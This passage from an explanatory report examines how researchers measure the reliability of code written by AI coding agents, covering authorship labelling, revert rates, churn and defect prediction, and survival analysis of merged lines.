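A careful study can report how its result changes under several assumptions about hidden code. Rahman and colleagues did this with the low, middle and high estimates of AI use in their baseline. They assumed in turn that developers never modified the hidden code, modified it as often as code from supervised agents, or modified it as often as human code.

### Why the human baseline is disappearing

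As more developers use agents, c rises. Robbes and colleagues estimated that 22% to 29% of a sample of about 128,000 active GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. By the end of May, their estimate was 32% to 38%. In the infrastructure study, disclosed agents opened about 700 to 1,300 PRs a month from June 2025 onwards, while PRs from silent agents kept increasing and have outnumbered those from disclosed agents since November 2025. Searches that find only disclosed agents therefore miss a growing share of agent work.

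Better detection would not fully solve the problem, because the remaining human code may become unusual. It might come mostly from developers who distrust AI, or from tasks that developers consider too delicate for an agent. Robbes and colleagues mention a productivity experiment that its researchers did not complete because developers were increasingly unwilling to work without AI.

Using code from before 2025 as the baseline would avoid most of the contamination, but that code had different maintainers, users and tools around it. Comparing agents with one another doesn't require a human baseline, but it still requires accurate labels and can't show whether agents write more reliable code than people.

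### Recording authorship line by line

Coding tools could record who wrote each line as they edit the file, instead of leaving people to guess afterwards. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a shared format for these records. Each record identifies a range of lines in a file and can label it as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The record can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code.

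To look up a line, a developer would find its commit with `git blame`, open the record for that commit, and find the range that includes the line. For the bookshop's checkout, the records could distinguish the three lines a developer corrected from the agent's other lines in the same PR. A record can also include a hash, a short string calculated from the text, which helps identify moved lines.

The proposal does not specify where to keep the records. One option is Git notes, which attach extra information to a commit without altering it. Git AI stores line-level authorship this way, and the *agent-trace CLI* uses notes to share records in Cursor's format. Git does not normally copy notes when somebody downloads a repository, so an outside researcher would have to fetch them separately, and only could if the project had published them.

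Merging can still break the link between a record and the commit it describes. Rebasing a branch, which means replaying its commits on top of a newer version of the project, gives the commits new identifiers, and so does squashing them. A record that points to an old identifier may then match nothing in the main history. Of the 2,794 merged PRs in the later study by Rahman and colleagues, 2,575 had been squashed or rebased. Cursor leaves this problem to the developers of each tool.

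Agent Trace was still a draft in January 2026. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks rated the format "Assess" in *Agent Trace* (2026) and reported early interest from teams that wanted to trace AI changes. Even if many tools adopt it, how complete the records are will depend on the tools that write them. An editor that logs its own agent's work may not recognise code that somebody pastes in from a chatbot, and could record it as human-written.

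## How often is agent code reverted?

Once researchers know which changes an agent wrote, they can count how many of them developers later reverted. Published revert rates for agent code range from 0.17% to 14.5%, and much of that spread comes from the studies counting different things.

### How studies find reverts

The command `git revert` undoes an earlier commit by creating a new commit that removes the lines the earlier one added and restores the lines it deleted. The original commit stays in the history. Merged PRs on GitHub also have a Revert button, which opens a new PR that undoes the merge, according to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*.

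When a developer reverts a commit, Git creates a new commit whose default subject line is "Revert" followed by the original subject in quotation marks. The body of the message begins "This reverts" and gives the original commit's identifier. In *Why are Commits being Reverted?*, Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016) searched for this wording and used the identifiers to find the reverted commits. The method makes few mistakes because the message identifies the reverted commit. But it misses reverts where developers rewrote the message, or used the option that undoes several commits at once and leaves them to write their own.

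A looser method is to search commit messages or PR titles for the word "revert". This finds messages that people wrote by hand, but the word alone doesn't show which change they undid.

Researchers can also find reverts by comparing code instead of reading commit messages. In *Characterizing and identifying reverted commits*, Yan, Xia and colleagues (2019) looked for later commits that exactly reversed an earlier commit's edits to at least one file, and combined the results with a search for Git's standard message. In the data-processing project Hadoop, they found a commit whose message mentioned "Reverting the previous trunk merge" but didn't give the identifier of the reverted commit. Comparing code can also count planned changes as reverts. For example, if a developer turns a setting on for a week and then turns it off, the second edit exactly reverses the first.

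In the bookshop example, a maintainer reverted the agent's second commit on day 80, and Git's revert message would identify that commit. If the shop had instead squashed the PR into one commit when merging it, the 25 lines would not have had their own commit, and the maintainer would probably have deleted them by hand, perhaps with the message "Stop customers combining codes". A search for "revert" would miss this deletion. A comparison of the code would also miss it if all 100 lines were in one file, because the deletion reverses only part of the original edit.

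### Why developers revert code

Shimagaki and colleagues studied two phone-software projects at Sony Mobile and four open-source projects, and found that developers had reverted roughly 1% to 5% of commits. They could establish a reason for 47% of the reverting commits, and sorted the reasons into 13 categories. Six concerned the team's own work, such as code that didn't compile, incomplete fixes and new bugs. The other seven involved outside parties, such as a customer dropping a feature or a supplier fixing a problem that the team had been working around.

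The reasons for reverts varied greatly between projects. Outside parties accounted for 80% and 86% of the classified reverts in the two Sony projects, which relied on code from Google and Qualcomm. In the two Android versions studied, over 70% of the classified reverts concerned the team's own work. A 3% revert rate could therefore reflect careless programming in one project and slow suppliers in another.

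Yan and colleagues found that developers reverted 2.53% of 125,241 commits in ten Java projects, with rates from 1.21% in Jenkins to 4.66% in HBase. An automatic method that traces bug fixes back to earlier commits flagged only 39% of the reverted commits as having introduced a defect. The true share may be higher, because a revert can remove a bug before anyone writes a fix that the method could trace.

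*Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018), a study of Linux kernel patches, offers a precedent for comparing human work with work done by tools. It reports that developers later reverted 2.81% of patches written entirely by hand, 0.27% of patches that people wrote in response to a bug-finding tool's warning, and 0.32% of patches that a tool generated from a fix pattern. The tools probably dealt with simpler problems, so the roughly tenfold gap doesn't show that tools produce better patches. The median time to revert a patch prompted by a bug-finding tool was 250 days, so a study that tracked patches for only 90 days would miss most of those reverts.

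### The published rates

Four studies from 2026 give figures for coding agents. Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* covers a single repository, which contains the core of the .NET software platform. The census by Khosravani and Mockus compares agents' commits with human commits in the same projects. Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* follows merged PRs from AIDev for 90 days. *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, by Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, examines 33,580 agent PRs for revert commits.

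| Source | What counts as a revert | Rate for agents | Rate for the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A later merged PR has "revert" in its title and refers to the original PR | Copilot 0.6% (3 of 535) | 0.8% (33 of 4,251) |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Someone reverts the commit; detection method not given | Claude Code 1.1%, Aider 0.17%, OpenHands 1.38% | 1.6%, 0.90% and 1.03% respectively |
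| Kraishan | Within 90 days of the merge, a commit with revert-style wording touches the file that the PR changed most | Codex 6.1%, Claude Code 10.5%, Cursor 11.4%, Copilot 12.5%, Devin 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Oukay and colleagues | The agent's PR contains a reverting commit | Codex 0.7%, Copilot 7.6%, all five agents 2.66% | None |

Copilot's rate is 0.6%, 7.6% or 12.5%, depending on the study. The projects differ, but so do the events that each study counted.

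### Why the rates differ more than tenfold

Kraishan's rates are the highest, and they probably include many reverts of changes other than the agent's. For each PR, the study retrieved later commits to the file that the PR had changed most, then flagged those with revert-style messages. Kraishan doesn't describe any step that links the flagged commit to the PR. If a developer at the bookshop added a new payment method to the checkout file and reverted it a week later, the agent's discount PR would count as reverted even though all its code was still there.

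This matters most for busy files. Suppose that 1% of all commits are reverts and that a file receives 12 commits in the 90 days after a PR. The chance that at least one of them is a revert is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. That is close to Kraishan's 11.5% for human PRs, yet none of these reverts has to undo the original PR. Actual commit counts will vary, but a normal rate of reverts per commit could produce a very high rate per PR.

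Kraishan concludes that developers reverted Codex's PRs about half as often as human ones. File activity alone can't explain the difference, because the files Codex changed received slightly more later commits than the files people changed. The choice of projects might explain it. The human PRs came from 810 repositories, which contained only 9,750 of the study's agent PRs. The Codex figure covers 17,756 PRs, so at least 45% of them came from other repositories, where developers may revert less often or describe their reverts differently.

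The 2.66% that Oukay and colleagues report is the share of PRs that contain a reverting commit, although they describe their subject as agent code that developers reverted after integration. Such a commit could undo something the agent added earlier in the same PR, before it was merged, rather than merged agent code. It could also undo someone else's older change, since reverting is one of the task types in AIDev.

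The study's 33,580 PRs also appear to include many that maintainers never merged. The total almost matches AIDev's subset of 33,596 PRs from popular projects, and *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers merged 24,014 of those. Copilot's high rate could reflect thorough review. Kraishan found that Copilot's PRs received the most human reviews of any agent's, an average of 3.6 each. An agent that revises its work in response to comments has more occasions to undo a commit.

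Microsoft's definition is closer to what most people mean by a revert rate, because it links each revert to a merged PR. Microsoft acknowledges that its rate may be slightly too low, since developers can undo a change without putting "revert" in a PR title. Microsoft also didn't follow every PR for the same length of time. About 59% of Copilot's PRs dated from January 2026 or later, and the data ended on 22 March, so developers had less than three months to revert them.

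The comparison group in dotnet/runtime mixes human PRs with 666 from automation bots. The post's author also estimates, from conversations with colleagues, that most of the team's PRs now involve significant AI help. Maintainers gave Copilot more limited tasks than they took on themselves, so similar revert rates don't show that it would do equally well on the same work.

The census is much larger and compares commits within the same projects, but Khosravani and Mockus don't explain how they detected reverts. Their index is also missing many recent commits, so it probably lacks some reverts. They argue that the comparison still holds if the gaps affect agent and human commits equally.

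Human revert rates in the census range from 0.90% to 1.6%, depending on which agent's projects the researchers examined. Ranking Aider above Claude Code simply because its revert rate is lower (0.17% versus 1.1%) would therefore be misleading. Developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits in the same projects, and those of OpenHands, an open-source agent, 34% more often. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that people often use OpenHands in new projects, where they experiment more. That explanation is incomplete because the human commits came from the same projects, but it could still be right if people gave OpenHands the more experimental work.

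### What was wrong with the code

Oukay and colleagues read 500 reverting commits and sorted the causes into eight categories and 25 more specific themes. These were the four most common categories:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Overengineering or unintended side effects | 22.33% |
| Code that works incorrectly | 22.13% |
| Poor code quality | 17.71% |
| Trouble with managing dependencies | 12.47% |

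They conclude that agents struggle mainly with a task's scope and context rather than with purely functional defects. The figures only modestly support this. The top two categories differ by about one commit. The top category also combines unintended side effects, which can be reliability failures, with overengineering, which mostly makes code harder to maintain, so its count doesn't show how many reverts concerned reliability.

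If many of these reverts happened before the merge, the categories describe the mistakes that agents and reviewers noticed while still working on a PR. Mistakes that get through review may be different, because a reviewer can spot an overengineered solution in a diff more easily than a bug that affects one customer in a thousand.

### How many pull requests a comparison needs

Reverts are so rare that revert rates would be hard to compare even with a perfect definition. In dotnet/runtime, Copilot had only three reverts, a rate of 0.6%, compared with 0.8% for the comparison group. Two more reverts would have raised Copilot's rate to 0.9%. The 95% confidence interval for Copilot's rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.6%, so its true rate could be double the comparison group's.

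Researchers can calculate in advance how large a sample they need. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If the true revert rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of merged PRs needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. For rates of 0.6% and 0.8%:

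n = 7.84 × (0.005964 + 0.007936) / 0.002² ≈ 27,000

Maintainers merged 535 of Copilot's PRs in dotnet/runtime in ten months. At that pace, reaching the required 27,000 would take about 42 years. The unrounded rates are slightly further apart and lower the requirement to about 22,400, which would still take about 35 years. The formula also treats every PR as independent. If one bad release leads developers to revert several related PRs at once, the study needs an even larger sample.

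Microsoft says the difference isn't statistically meaningful and that the data show "no red flags". That is reasonable if a red flag means a very high revert rate. A sample of this size could reliably detect a problem only if developers reverted Copilot's PRs roughly three times as often as the others, so it can't show that the two groups are equally reliable.

Larger differences in revert rates can be detected with fewer changes. Distinguishing the census's 1.1% from 1.6% takes about 8,400 commits in each group, and Khosravani and Mockus identified hundreds of thousands of commits by Claude Code, so chance probably doesn't explain that gap. The bigger doubts are about how the researchers detected reverts and which tasks developers gave the agent.

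Another study, by Sarkar at the University of Chicago, compared whole organisations before and after they adopted Cursor's agent. Cursor, which has an interest in the result, reports that merged PRs rose by 39% relative to the comparison group after its agent became the default, with no significant change in the revert rate. The trade publication LeadDev gives the sample as 24 organisations that used Cursor and eight that did not. With so few organisations, finding no significant change is weak evidence that the revert rate stayed the same. If it did stay the same, 39% more merged PRs would also mean 39% more reverts.

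### Does a revert mean the code was unreliable?

A revert is strong evidence that somebody rejected a change, because reverting takes effort and discards finished work. It is weaker evidence that the change was defective, and a low revert rate is even weaker evidence that the code is reliable.

Developers fix most defects by writing new code rather than reverting the old code. In the bookshop example, a developer would correct the negative total with a three-line change and keep the discount feature. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reverts made up only about 13% of fix-related commits in 22 large C and C++ projects. For agent code, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of merged PRs had a verified follow-up fix within 30 days, several times the revert rates from Microsoft and the census.

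Reverting also becomes harder with time, because other developers build on the new code and undoing it may conflict with their changes. Revert rates therefore capture problems that people notice early better than those they notice late. In the two Sony projects, developers took a median of six and four days to revert commits that had introduced bugs, and 83 and 37 days to revert commits that users had complained about.

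Some reverts have little to do with the code. Shimagaki and colleagues found that developers had reverted some commits for being on the wrong branch or having the wrong bug number in the message. Developers may also remove a change before a release and restore it afterwards. When someone reverts a revert, recent versions of Git start the new message with "Reapply", so researchers can find many of these cases and check whether the project eventually kept the code.

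Revert rates also depend on a project's habits. Some teams revert a change as soon as a test fails and investigate afterwards, while others leave it in place until somebody writes a fix. Teams that revert first will have higher revert rates even if their code is just as good, and their users may see fewer bugs. Comparing agents and people within one project removes most of this effect, unless maintainers treat the two differently, for example by hesitating to revert a colleague's work but not an agent's.

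Reading developers' explanations for reverts would help separate defects from other causes. Git's manual strongly recommends including an explanation, but many developers don't. Nam and colleagues started with 6,257 reverted changes and discarded about half, mostly because the messages didn't give a clear enough reason.

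## Does churn predict defects, and does it still do so for agent code?

Churn, or how much code changes over a period, gives researchers far more data than reverts do, because developers revert few changes but eventually edit most files. In software written by people, heavily churned code tends to have more defects. Researchers have barely tested whether this holds for code written by agents, which can rewrite a file in seconds.

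### Churn in Windows Server 2003

In the classic Microsoft study, *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (2005), Nagappan and Ball measured how much code changed between the original release of Windows Server 2003 and its first service pack, a large bundle of updates. The code had about 45 million lines and made up 2,465 binaries, the compiled program files that form the operating system. They used the changes in each binary to try to predict its defect density in the service pack, meaning defects per thousand lines.

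Absolute counts, such as the number of lines changed, were almost useless. Together they accounted for only about 5% of the variation in defect density (an R² of 0.052). Nagappan and Ball then calculated eight relative measures, most of which adjust for the size of the binary or the number of files and edits involved. These four had the strongest correlations with defect density, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in rank order:

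| Relative measure | Correlation with defect density |
|---|---|
| Lines added or changed ÷ total lines | 0.88 |
| Files changed ÷ total files | 0.87 |
| Lines deleted ÷ total lines | 0.80 |
| Weeks that files were open for editing ÷ total files | 0.73 |

The other four had correlations between 0.26 and 0.37. A model with all eight accounted for 81% of the variation. When Nagappan and Ball fitted the model to two-thirds of the binaries and used it on the rest, the predicted and actual densities had a rank correlation of 0.93.

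They also classified the binaries as fault-prone or not fault-prone, with 89% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge because they don't report how many binaries were fault-prone. If 80% were, a model that labeled every binary fault-prone would be 80% accurate.

Some of the correlation may arise because both line-based measures in the table share a denominator with defect density. Suppose two binaries each have 100 changed lines and 10 defects, but one has 1,000 lines in total and the other has 10,000. The smaller one has 10% churn and 10 defects per thousand lines, while the larger has 1% churn and 1 defect per thousand lines. Relative churn and defect density are both ten times higher in the smaller binary, even though the two binaries have the same number of changed lines and defects.

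This probably doesn't explain the whole result. *Explaining Failures Using Software Dependences and Churn Metrics* (Nagappan and Ball, 2006), a follow-up on the same operating system, found that churn and the dependencies between components could also predict failures after release. Other researchers have found change history useful for predicting whether a change introduced a defect, an outcome that avoids the shared denominator.

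### Is history a better guide than the code itself?

Researchers can also predict defects from the current code, using its length or its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), by Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, reviews several studies that compare code measures with history measures. Graves and colleagues found that history measures, such as the number of past defects, predicted defects better than complexity did. A study of the programming tool Eclipse found that history measures did at least as well as code measures. An earlier study by Kamei and others found that history measures outperformed code measures by a factor of 2.6 when it took into account how much code developers would have to check.

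Code measures still help predict defects. *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures* (Nagappan, Ball and Zeller, 2006) found that the failure-prone parts of five Microsoft systems tended to have more complex code. But no single set of complexity measures worked best for every system.

The amount of churn may also matter less than how scattered it is. *Studying the Impact of Social Structures on Software Quality* (2010) describes a large case study by Hassan in which models based on the complexity of changes outperformed those based on ordinary churn.

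High defect-prediction scores warrant some caution. *From Illusion to Insight* (2025) warns that many files appear in both the version used to train a model and the version used to test it. These files often keep their old label, so a model can score well by memorizing which files were buggy in the training version.

### How just-in-time prediction scores a commit

A warning that a whole file is risky leaves developers to find the problem themselves, perhaps a year after someone wrote the code. Just-in-time defect prediction scores each change as a developer submits it. Kamei and colleagues tested this on more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. They used 14 measures in five groups:

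| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Spread | Number of subsystems, directories and files changed, and how evenly the edits are distributed among the files |
| Size | Lines added, lines deleted, and the length of the files before the change |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a defect |
| History | How many developers had changed the files, how recently, and in how many separate changes |
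| Experience | The author's earlier changes overall, recently, and in the same subsystems |

They used entropy to measure how evenly a change's edits were spread across files. If a change modifies 30 lines in one file, 20 in a second and 10 in a third, its entropy is 1.46. Dividing by the maximum for three files, log₂ 3, gives a normalized score of about 0.92, where 1 would mean the edits were spread evenly.

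The model learns from past changes labeled by whether they introduced a defect. For most projects, Kamei and colleagues got these labels from SZZ, an algorithm that traces a bug fix back to the change that last touched the repaired lines. They then removed measures that nearly duplicated others and, based on Nagappan and Ball's results, divided the lines added and deleted by file length. Because most changes are harmless, they randomly discarded harmless ones from the training data until harmless and defect-introducing changes were equally common.

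The next step was to fit a logistic regression, which turns the measures into a probability:

probability of a defect = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Each x is one of the measures, and each b is a weight chosen to make the model best fit the known outcomes. The researchers divided each project's changes into ten parts, fitted the model to nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested every part. They flagged any change with a predicted probability above 0.5. On average, the models caught 64% of the changes that introduced defects, and 34% of the flagged changes had introduced one.

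Both figures depend on the 0.5 threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defective change a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Kamei and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.73.

That is good enough to help a reviewer decide where to look. The open-source projects averaged 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 introduced defects. The model would flag 3.4 changes a day, 1.3 of them correctly and 2.1 wrongly.

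Ranking changes by predicted risk is less helpful when reviewers have little time. Kamei and colleagues ranked changes this way and assumed reviewers had time for only 20% of the modified lines. Reviewers would have found 5% of the defective changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, compared with about 20% if they had reviewed changes in random order. The likely reason is that the highest-scoring changes were also very large. A second model, which predicted risk relative to the size of the change, raised the average to 35%.

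### Why the models transfer poorly

A new project has few past defects to learn from, so its developers might want to borrow a prediction model from an older project. In *Studying just-in-time defect prediction using cross-project models*, Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues (2016) found that borrowed models tend to work best when researchers choose the training data carefully.

The same amount of churn can mean different things in different projects. A 200-line commit may be ordinary where developers squash each PR into one commit, but a warning sign where they commit every small step. Defect rates also vary. About 20% of changes introduced a defect in the open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, compared with 2.5% in one of the commercial projects. A model fitted to the open-source projects would probably flag far too many changes in that commercial one.

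Models also become outdated within a single project. *KG-Commit* (2026) cites McIntosh and Kamei's finding that the kinds of changes that later need fixing shift over time. If ordinary changes in a team's work can weaken a model, replacing many human developers with agents could weaken it considerably more.

### What changes when an agent writes the code

The experience measures are the most obvious problem. Kamei and colleagues counted an author's earlier changes and gave recent ones more weight. An author who made three changes this year, four last year and three the year before would score 3/1 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 6. By this measure, Copilot, with 535 merged PRs, would soon look like one of the most experienced contributors to dotnet/runtime. But a high count doesn't mean the agent remembers its earlier work, beyond what it can find in the repository. Its developer may also have replaced the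 underlying model several times. And when an agent commits under a person's name, the count combines the person's changes with the agent's.

The purpose measure has a different weakness. Kamei and colleagues identified fixes partly by searching change descriptions for words such as "bug" and "fix". *Agent or Human?* (2026) reports that the typical Claude Code commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 for human commits in the same projects. A longer message is more likely to include one of those words even if the commit isn't a fix. The study found smaller differences in the code changes themselves, and these varied by agent.

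Commit size may also mislead. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with agents were larger than those made by people alone. But *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that whole PRs had similar median sizes, 90 lines for agents and 88 for people, and that agents changed slightly fewer files. A model trained on human commits could therefore rate agent work as riskier just because agents divide it into fewer commits, and ranking agents by its scores would partly rank them by commit size.

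Churn may also mean something different for agent code, because an agent can rewrite code with so little effort. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) defines a PR's churn as all lines added plus all lines deleted across its commits. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and then replaces all of them twice before the merge. The PR's churn is 100 + 200 + 200 = 500, although the final diff has only 100 lines. We might suspect that a person who did this was struggling with the problem, but an agent might do it in minutes because a reviewer preferred another style.

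Refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, also makes churn harder to interpret. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) points out that leading just-in-time models don't account for it. If an agent renames a function in 40 files, such a model could rate the change as dangerous because it is large and widely spread.

### The closest tests on agent code

No published study appears to have fitted a just-in-time defect model to agent commits. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares how often agent and human PRs introduce bugs, but that doesn't show whether churn predicts which PRs do.

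The closest test is *Who Finishes the Job?*, which examines whether information available at merge could predict which agent PRs would need a verified follow-up fix within 30 days. One candidate predictor was churn, measured as the number of lines changed after the agent first pushed its work, which is roughly the iteration described above. Across all projects combined, churn was almost the same for PRs that needed a fix and those that didn't.

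The study then compared PRs within the same repository, adjusting for the number of files changed. Ten times the churn was associated with 1.3 times the odds of a later fix, and ten times the commits with 6.1 times the odds. For a PR with the study's average 4.5% chance of needing a fix, the chance would be about 5.8% with ten times the churn and 22% with ten times the commits. Most agent PRs have only a few commits, so tenfold differences in commits are much rarer than tenfold differences in churn. Even so, the number of commits seems to be a better predictor of fixes than churn. A hard task could cause both the extra commits and the later fix.

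This analysis covered only agent PRs, so it can't show whether churn predicts defects less well for agents than for people. To find out, researchers would need to fit the same model to agent and human changes in the same repositories and compare the AUCs.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tried to predict a broader outcome, whether anyone would modify a file after an agent's PR had changed it. They used 6,661 files from 155 repositories and always tested their models on repositories left out of training. The best model based on the words and short phrases in the code reached an AUC of about 0.70. A simple logistic regression that used only the file's size and the number of changes to it in the previous three months did better, at 0.78.

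The result resembles the older finding that history predicts defects better than code does, but it concerns later modifications rather than defects. Developers later modified 79.7% of the files in the sample, whereas only 4.5% of the agent PRs in *Who Finishes the Job?* had a verified fix within 30 days. A file also counted as modified if somebody edited a part that the agent had never touched. The simple model may therefore have learned mainly that files that change often keep changing, which is useful for planning but is weak evidence about the quality of the agent's work.

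The code-based models were also poor at predicting which lines would change. Developers later modified 36.7% of the lines the models ranked in the top 10% of each file, compared with 39.7% when choosing the longest lines and 30.1% when choosing at random.

Rahman and colleagues also tried to predict when developers would modify a file. Measures of the author's track record in the repository ranked only fifth and sixth among eight predictors. This fits the idea that experience matters little for agents, but the evidence is weak because the model was only slightly better than guessing.

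### Four meanings of churn

Several studies skip prediction and simply report how much AI-written code churns. The company GitClear, Pham and Ghaleb, and Kraishan all define churn differently, and none of them uses the count of added and deleted lines from *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* Here are the four definitions applied to the bookshop's 100-line PR:

| Source | Definition of churn | Bookshop's PR |
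|---|---|---|
| *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* | Lines added plus lines deleted across the PR's own commits | 100 lines |
| GitClear | Share of lines that developers revert or update less than two weeks after writing them | 12% |
| Pham and Ghaleb | Share of new functions and classes that a later commit removes | 20%, if the PR added five functions and the revert removed one |
| Kraishan | Later commits to the PR's most-changed file within 90 days, per 100 lines changed in the PR | 3.0, if all three later edits touched that file |

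### GitClear and the worry about disposable code

GitClear did much to start the worry that AI-written code is disposable. According to Rahman and colleagues, the company analysed about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that two-week churn was rising as AI assistants spread. GitClear sells software for analysing developers' code, so it has a commercial interest in persuading managers that they need to monitor churn.

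The analysis can't show that AI caused the rise. Robbes and colleagues note that GitClear had no record of which developers were using Copilot, so something else that changed over those years could be responsible. They also cite a study that compared projects before and after they adopted AI tools and found no significant change in churn. The period GitClear analyzed also ended before the agents discussed here were available. AI assistants at that time mostly suggested code for a developer to accept.

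Rahman and colleagues applied the same two-week window to merged code from 2025, giving each PR equal weight. Developers modified 12.0% of Devin's lines within 14 days, 9.6% of human lines, and 8.3% of lines from the other four agents. These figures don't suggest that agent code in general is disposable. But they count only changes made after the merge, so they leave out rewriting during review, which GitClear's definition could include.

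### Functions that soon disappear

Pham and Ghaleb's results look worse for agents. They searched AIDev's PR diffs for new functions and classes in TypeScript, Python and Go. Later commits removed 7.33% of the 7,338 that agents had added and 4.10% of the 8,089 that people had added. Among those removed, the median time to removal was 3 days for agents and 34 days for people.

One proposed explanation is that agents do more work on documentation and tests, which change quickly. In one documentation PR, an agent added a function that another PR removed two days later. A removed function isn't necessarily defective, and a search of diffs could count a renamed function as removed.

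The 31-day gap between these medians may partly reflect when the PRs were opened. Codex opened about 65% of the agent PRs in the sample, but OpenAI launched it in mid-May 2025 and the agent PRs end in July. Few of its functions could therefore have been recorded as removed more than two months after they were added. The human PRs began in January, which left more time to record later removals. The shorter observation period doesn't explain the higher removal rate for agents' functions, however, because it gave developers less time to remove them.

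A bigger concern is that Pham and Ghaleb probably missed most later edits. They report that later PRs modified only 3.36% of the new files that people had added and 14.36% of those that agents had added. In the established projects that Rahman and colleagues studied, developers later modified more than 80% of the files changed by either group. The two studies chose files differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Pham and Ghaleb seem to have looked for edits only among the PRs in their data, which included just a sample of human PRs. If a person deleted a colleague's function in a PR outside that sample, the function would appear to have survived, which could make human code look more durable than it was.

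### Why large pull requests look stable

Kraishan reaches a more favourable conclusion, that none of the five agents creates a higher maintenance burden per line than people do. The measure behind this is:

churn = 100 × F / C

F is the number of commits to the PR's most-changed file in the 90 days after the merge, and C is the number of lines the PR changed. The bookshop's PR scores 100 × 3 / 100 = 3.0.

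Claude Code's PRs had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people. A PR with three follow-up commits would score 0.6 if it changed 495 lines and 5.8 if it changed 52. The actual median scores were 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, so a gap of about this size would appear even if both groups' files received the same number of later commits.

Kraishan compares groups with Cliff's delta. Across all pairs of one agent PR and one human PR, this is the share in which the agent value is higher minus the share in which the human value is higher. The difference between Claude Code and people was negligible for raw counts, but after dividing by PR size it was −0.33, which Kraishan classes as medium. Nearly all of Claude Code's apparent advantage therefore comes from the size of its PRs.

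Copilot's result is more robust, because its delta was −0.20 before the division and −0.16 after it. But F counts every commit to the file, including those that don't change the agent's lines, so Copilot may simply have worked on files that were changed less often.

Dividing by size would make more sense if F covered the whole PR, since a larger PR gives developers more code to revisit. But Kraishan followed only one file per PR to limit requests to GitHub, so there is little reason to expect F to grow in proportion to C. Comparing PRs of similar size would remove most of this distortion. Tracking the PR's own lines in every file it changed would also exclude edits to other people's code.

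## How long does agent code survive after it is merged?

Researchers can measure how long an agent's code lasts by tracking each line from the merge until somebody changes or deletes it. The main difficulty is that much of the code is still unchanged when the study ends, so its full lifespan is unknown. This is called censoring, and it also occurs in medical trials that end while some patients are still alive. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to handle censoring, also works for code.

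### Birth, event and censoring

A survival study needs a starting point, an event and an end date. For code, the starting point, or birth, is usually the merge, and the event is usually the first later commit that changes or deletes the code. Code with no event by the end date is censored, like the bookshop's 60 untouched lines on day 180.

The percentage of merged code that survives doesn't account for how long each piece was observed. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes a lung cancer trial in which 81.4% of patients relapsed in one group and 69.2% in the other. It calls these figures potentially misleading because they leave out how long the patients had stayed well. Raw survival figures for code can mislead in the same way when agent lines are younger than human lines.

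Leaving out lines that are still in place biases the sample, because a line written shortly before the end of the study is then included only if somebody removed it quickly. It also discards a lot of data. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, tried it on lines from 120 TypeScript projects and lost about three-quarters of the sample. Only one of 15 features of the remaining lines had a significant effect on how long they lasted, compared with six in a survival analysis of all the lines.

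Survival analysis requires what Clark and colleagues call uninformative censoring. Code that drops out of observation on day 30 must have the same prospects as code that researchers can still follow. In a repository study, the newest code has the shortest follow-up. If a better model wrote that code, it might last longer than the older code, and the survival estimate would not reflect this.

### A survival curve for ten changes

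Suppose an agent has ten merged changes. Developers modify three of them, on days 5, 20 and 60. Two others are only 30 days old when the study ends, and the remaining five are still untouched at day 90. The standard way to estimate survival from such data is the Kaplan-Meier method, which updates the estimate each time an event happens:

S(t) = S(previous event) × (n − d) / n

S(t) is the estimated share of changes that survive to age t, n is the number of changes that are unmodified and still under observation just before the event, and d is the number of those that developers then modify.

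| Day | What happens | Changes under observation just before | Share that survives the day | Estimated survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Developers modify one change | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 20 | Developers modify one change | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 30 | Observation ends for two changes | 8 | All | 0.80 |
| 60 | Developers modify one change | 6 | 5/6 | 0.67 |
| 90 | Observation ends for five changes | 5 | All | 0.67 |

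The estimate at day 90 is 0.9 × 8/9 × 5/6, or about 67%. The two censored changes count as survivors on days 5 and 20, when researchers could still see them, and then leave the calculation. We would get 7 out of 10, or 70%, if we assumed they lasted until day 90, and 5 out of 8, or 62.5%, if we ignored them.

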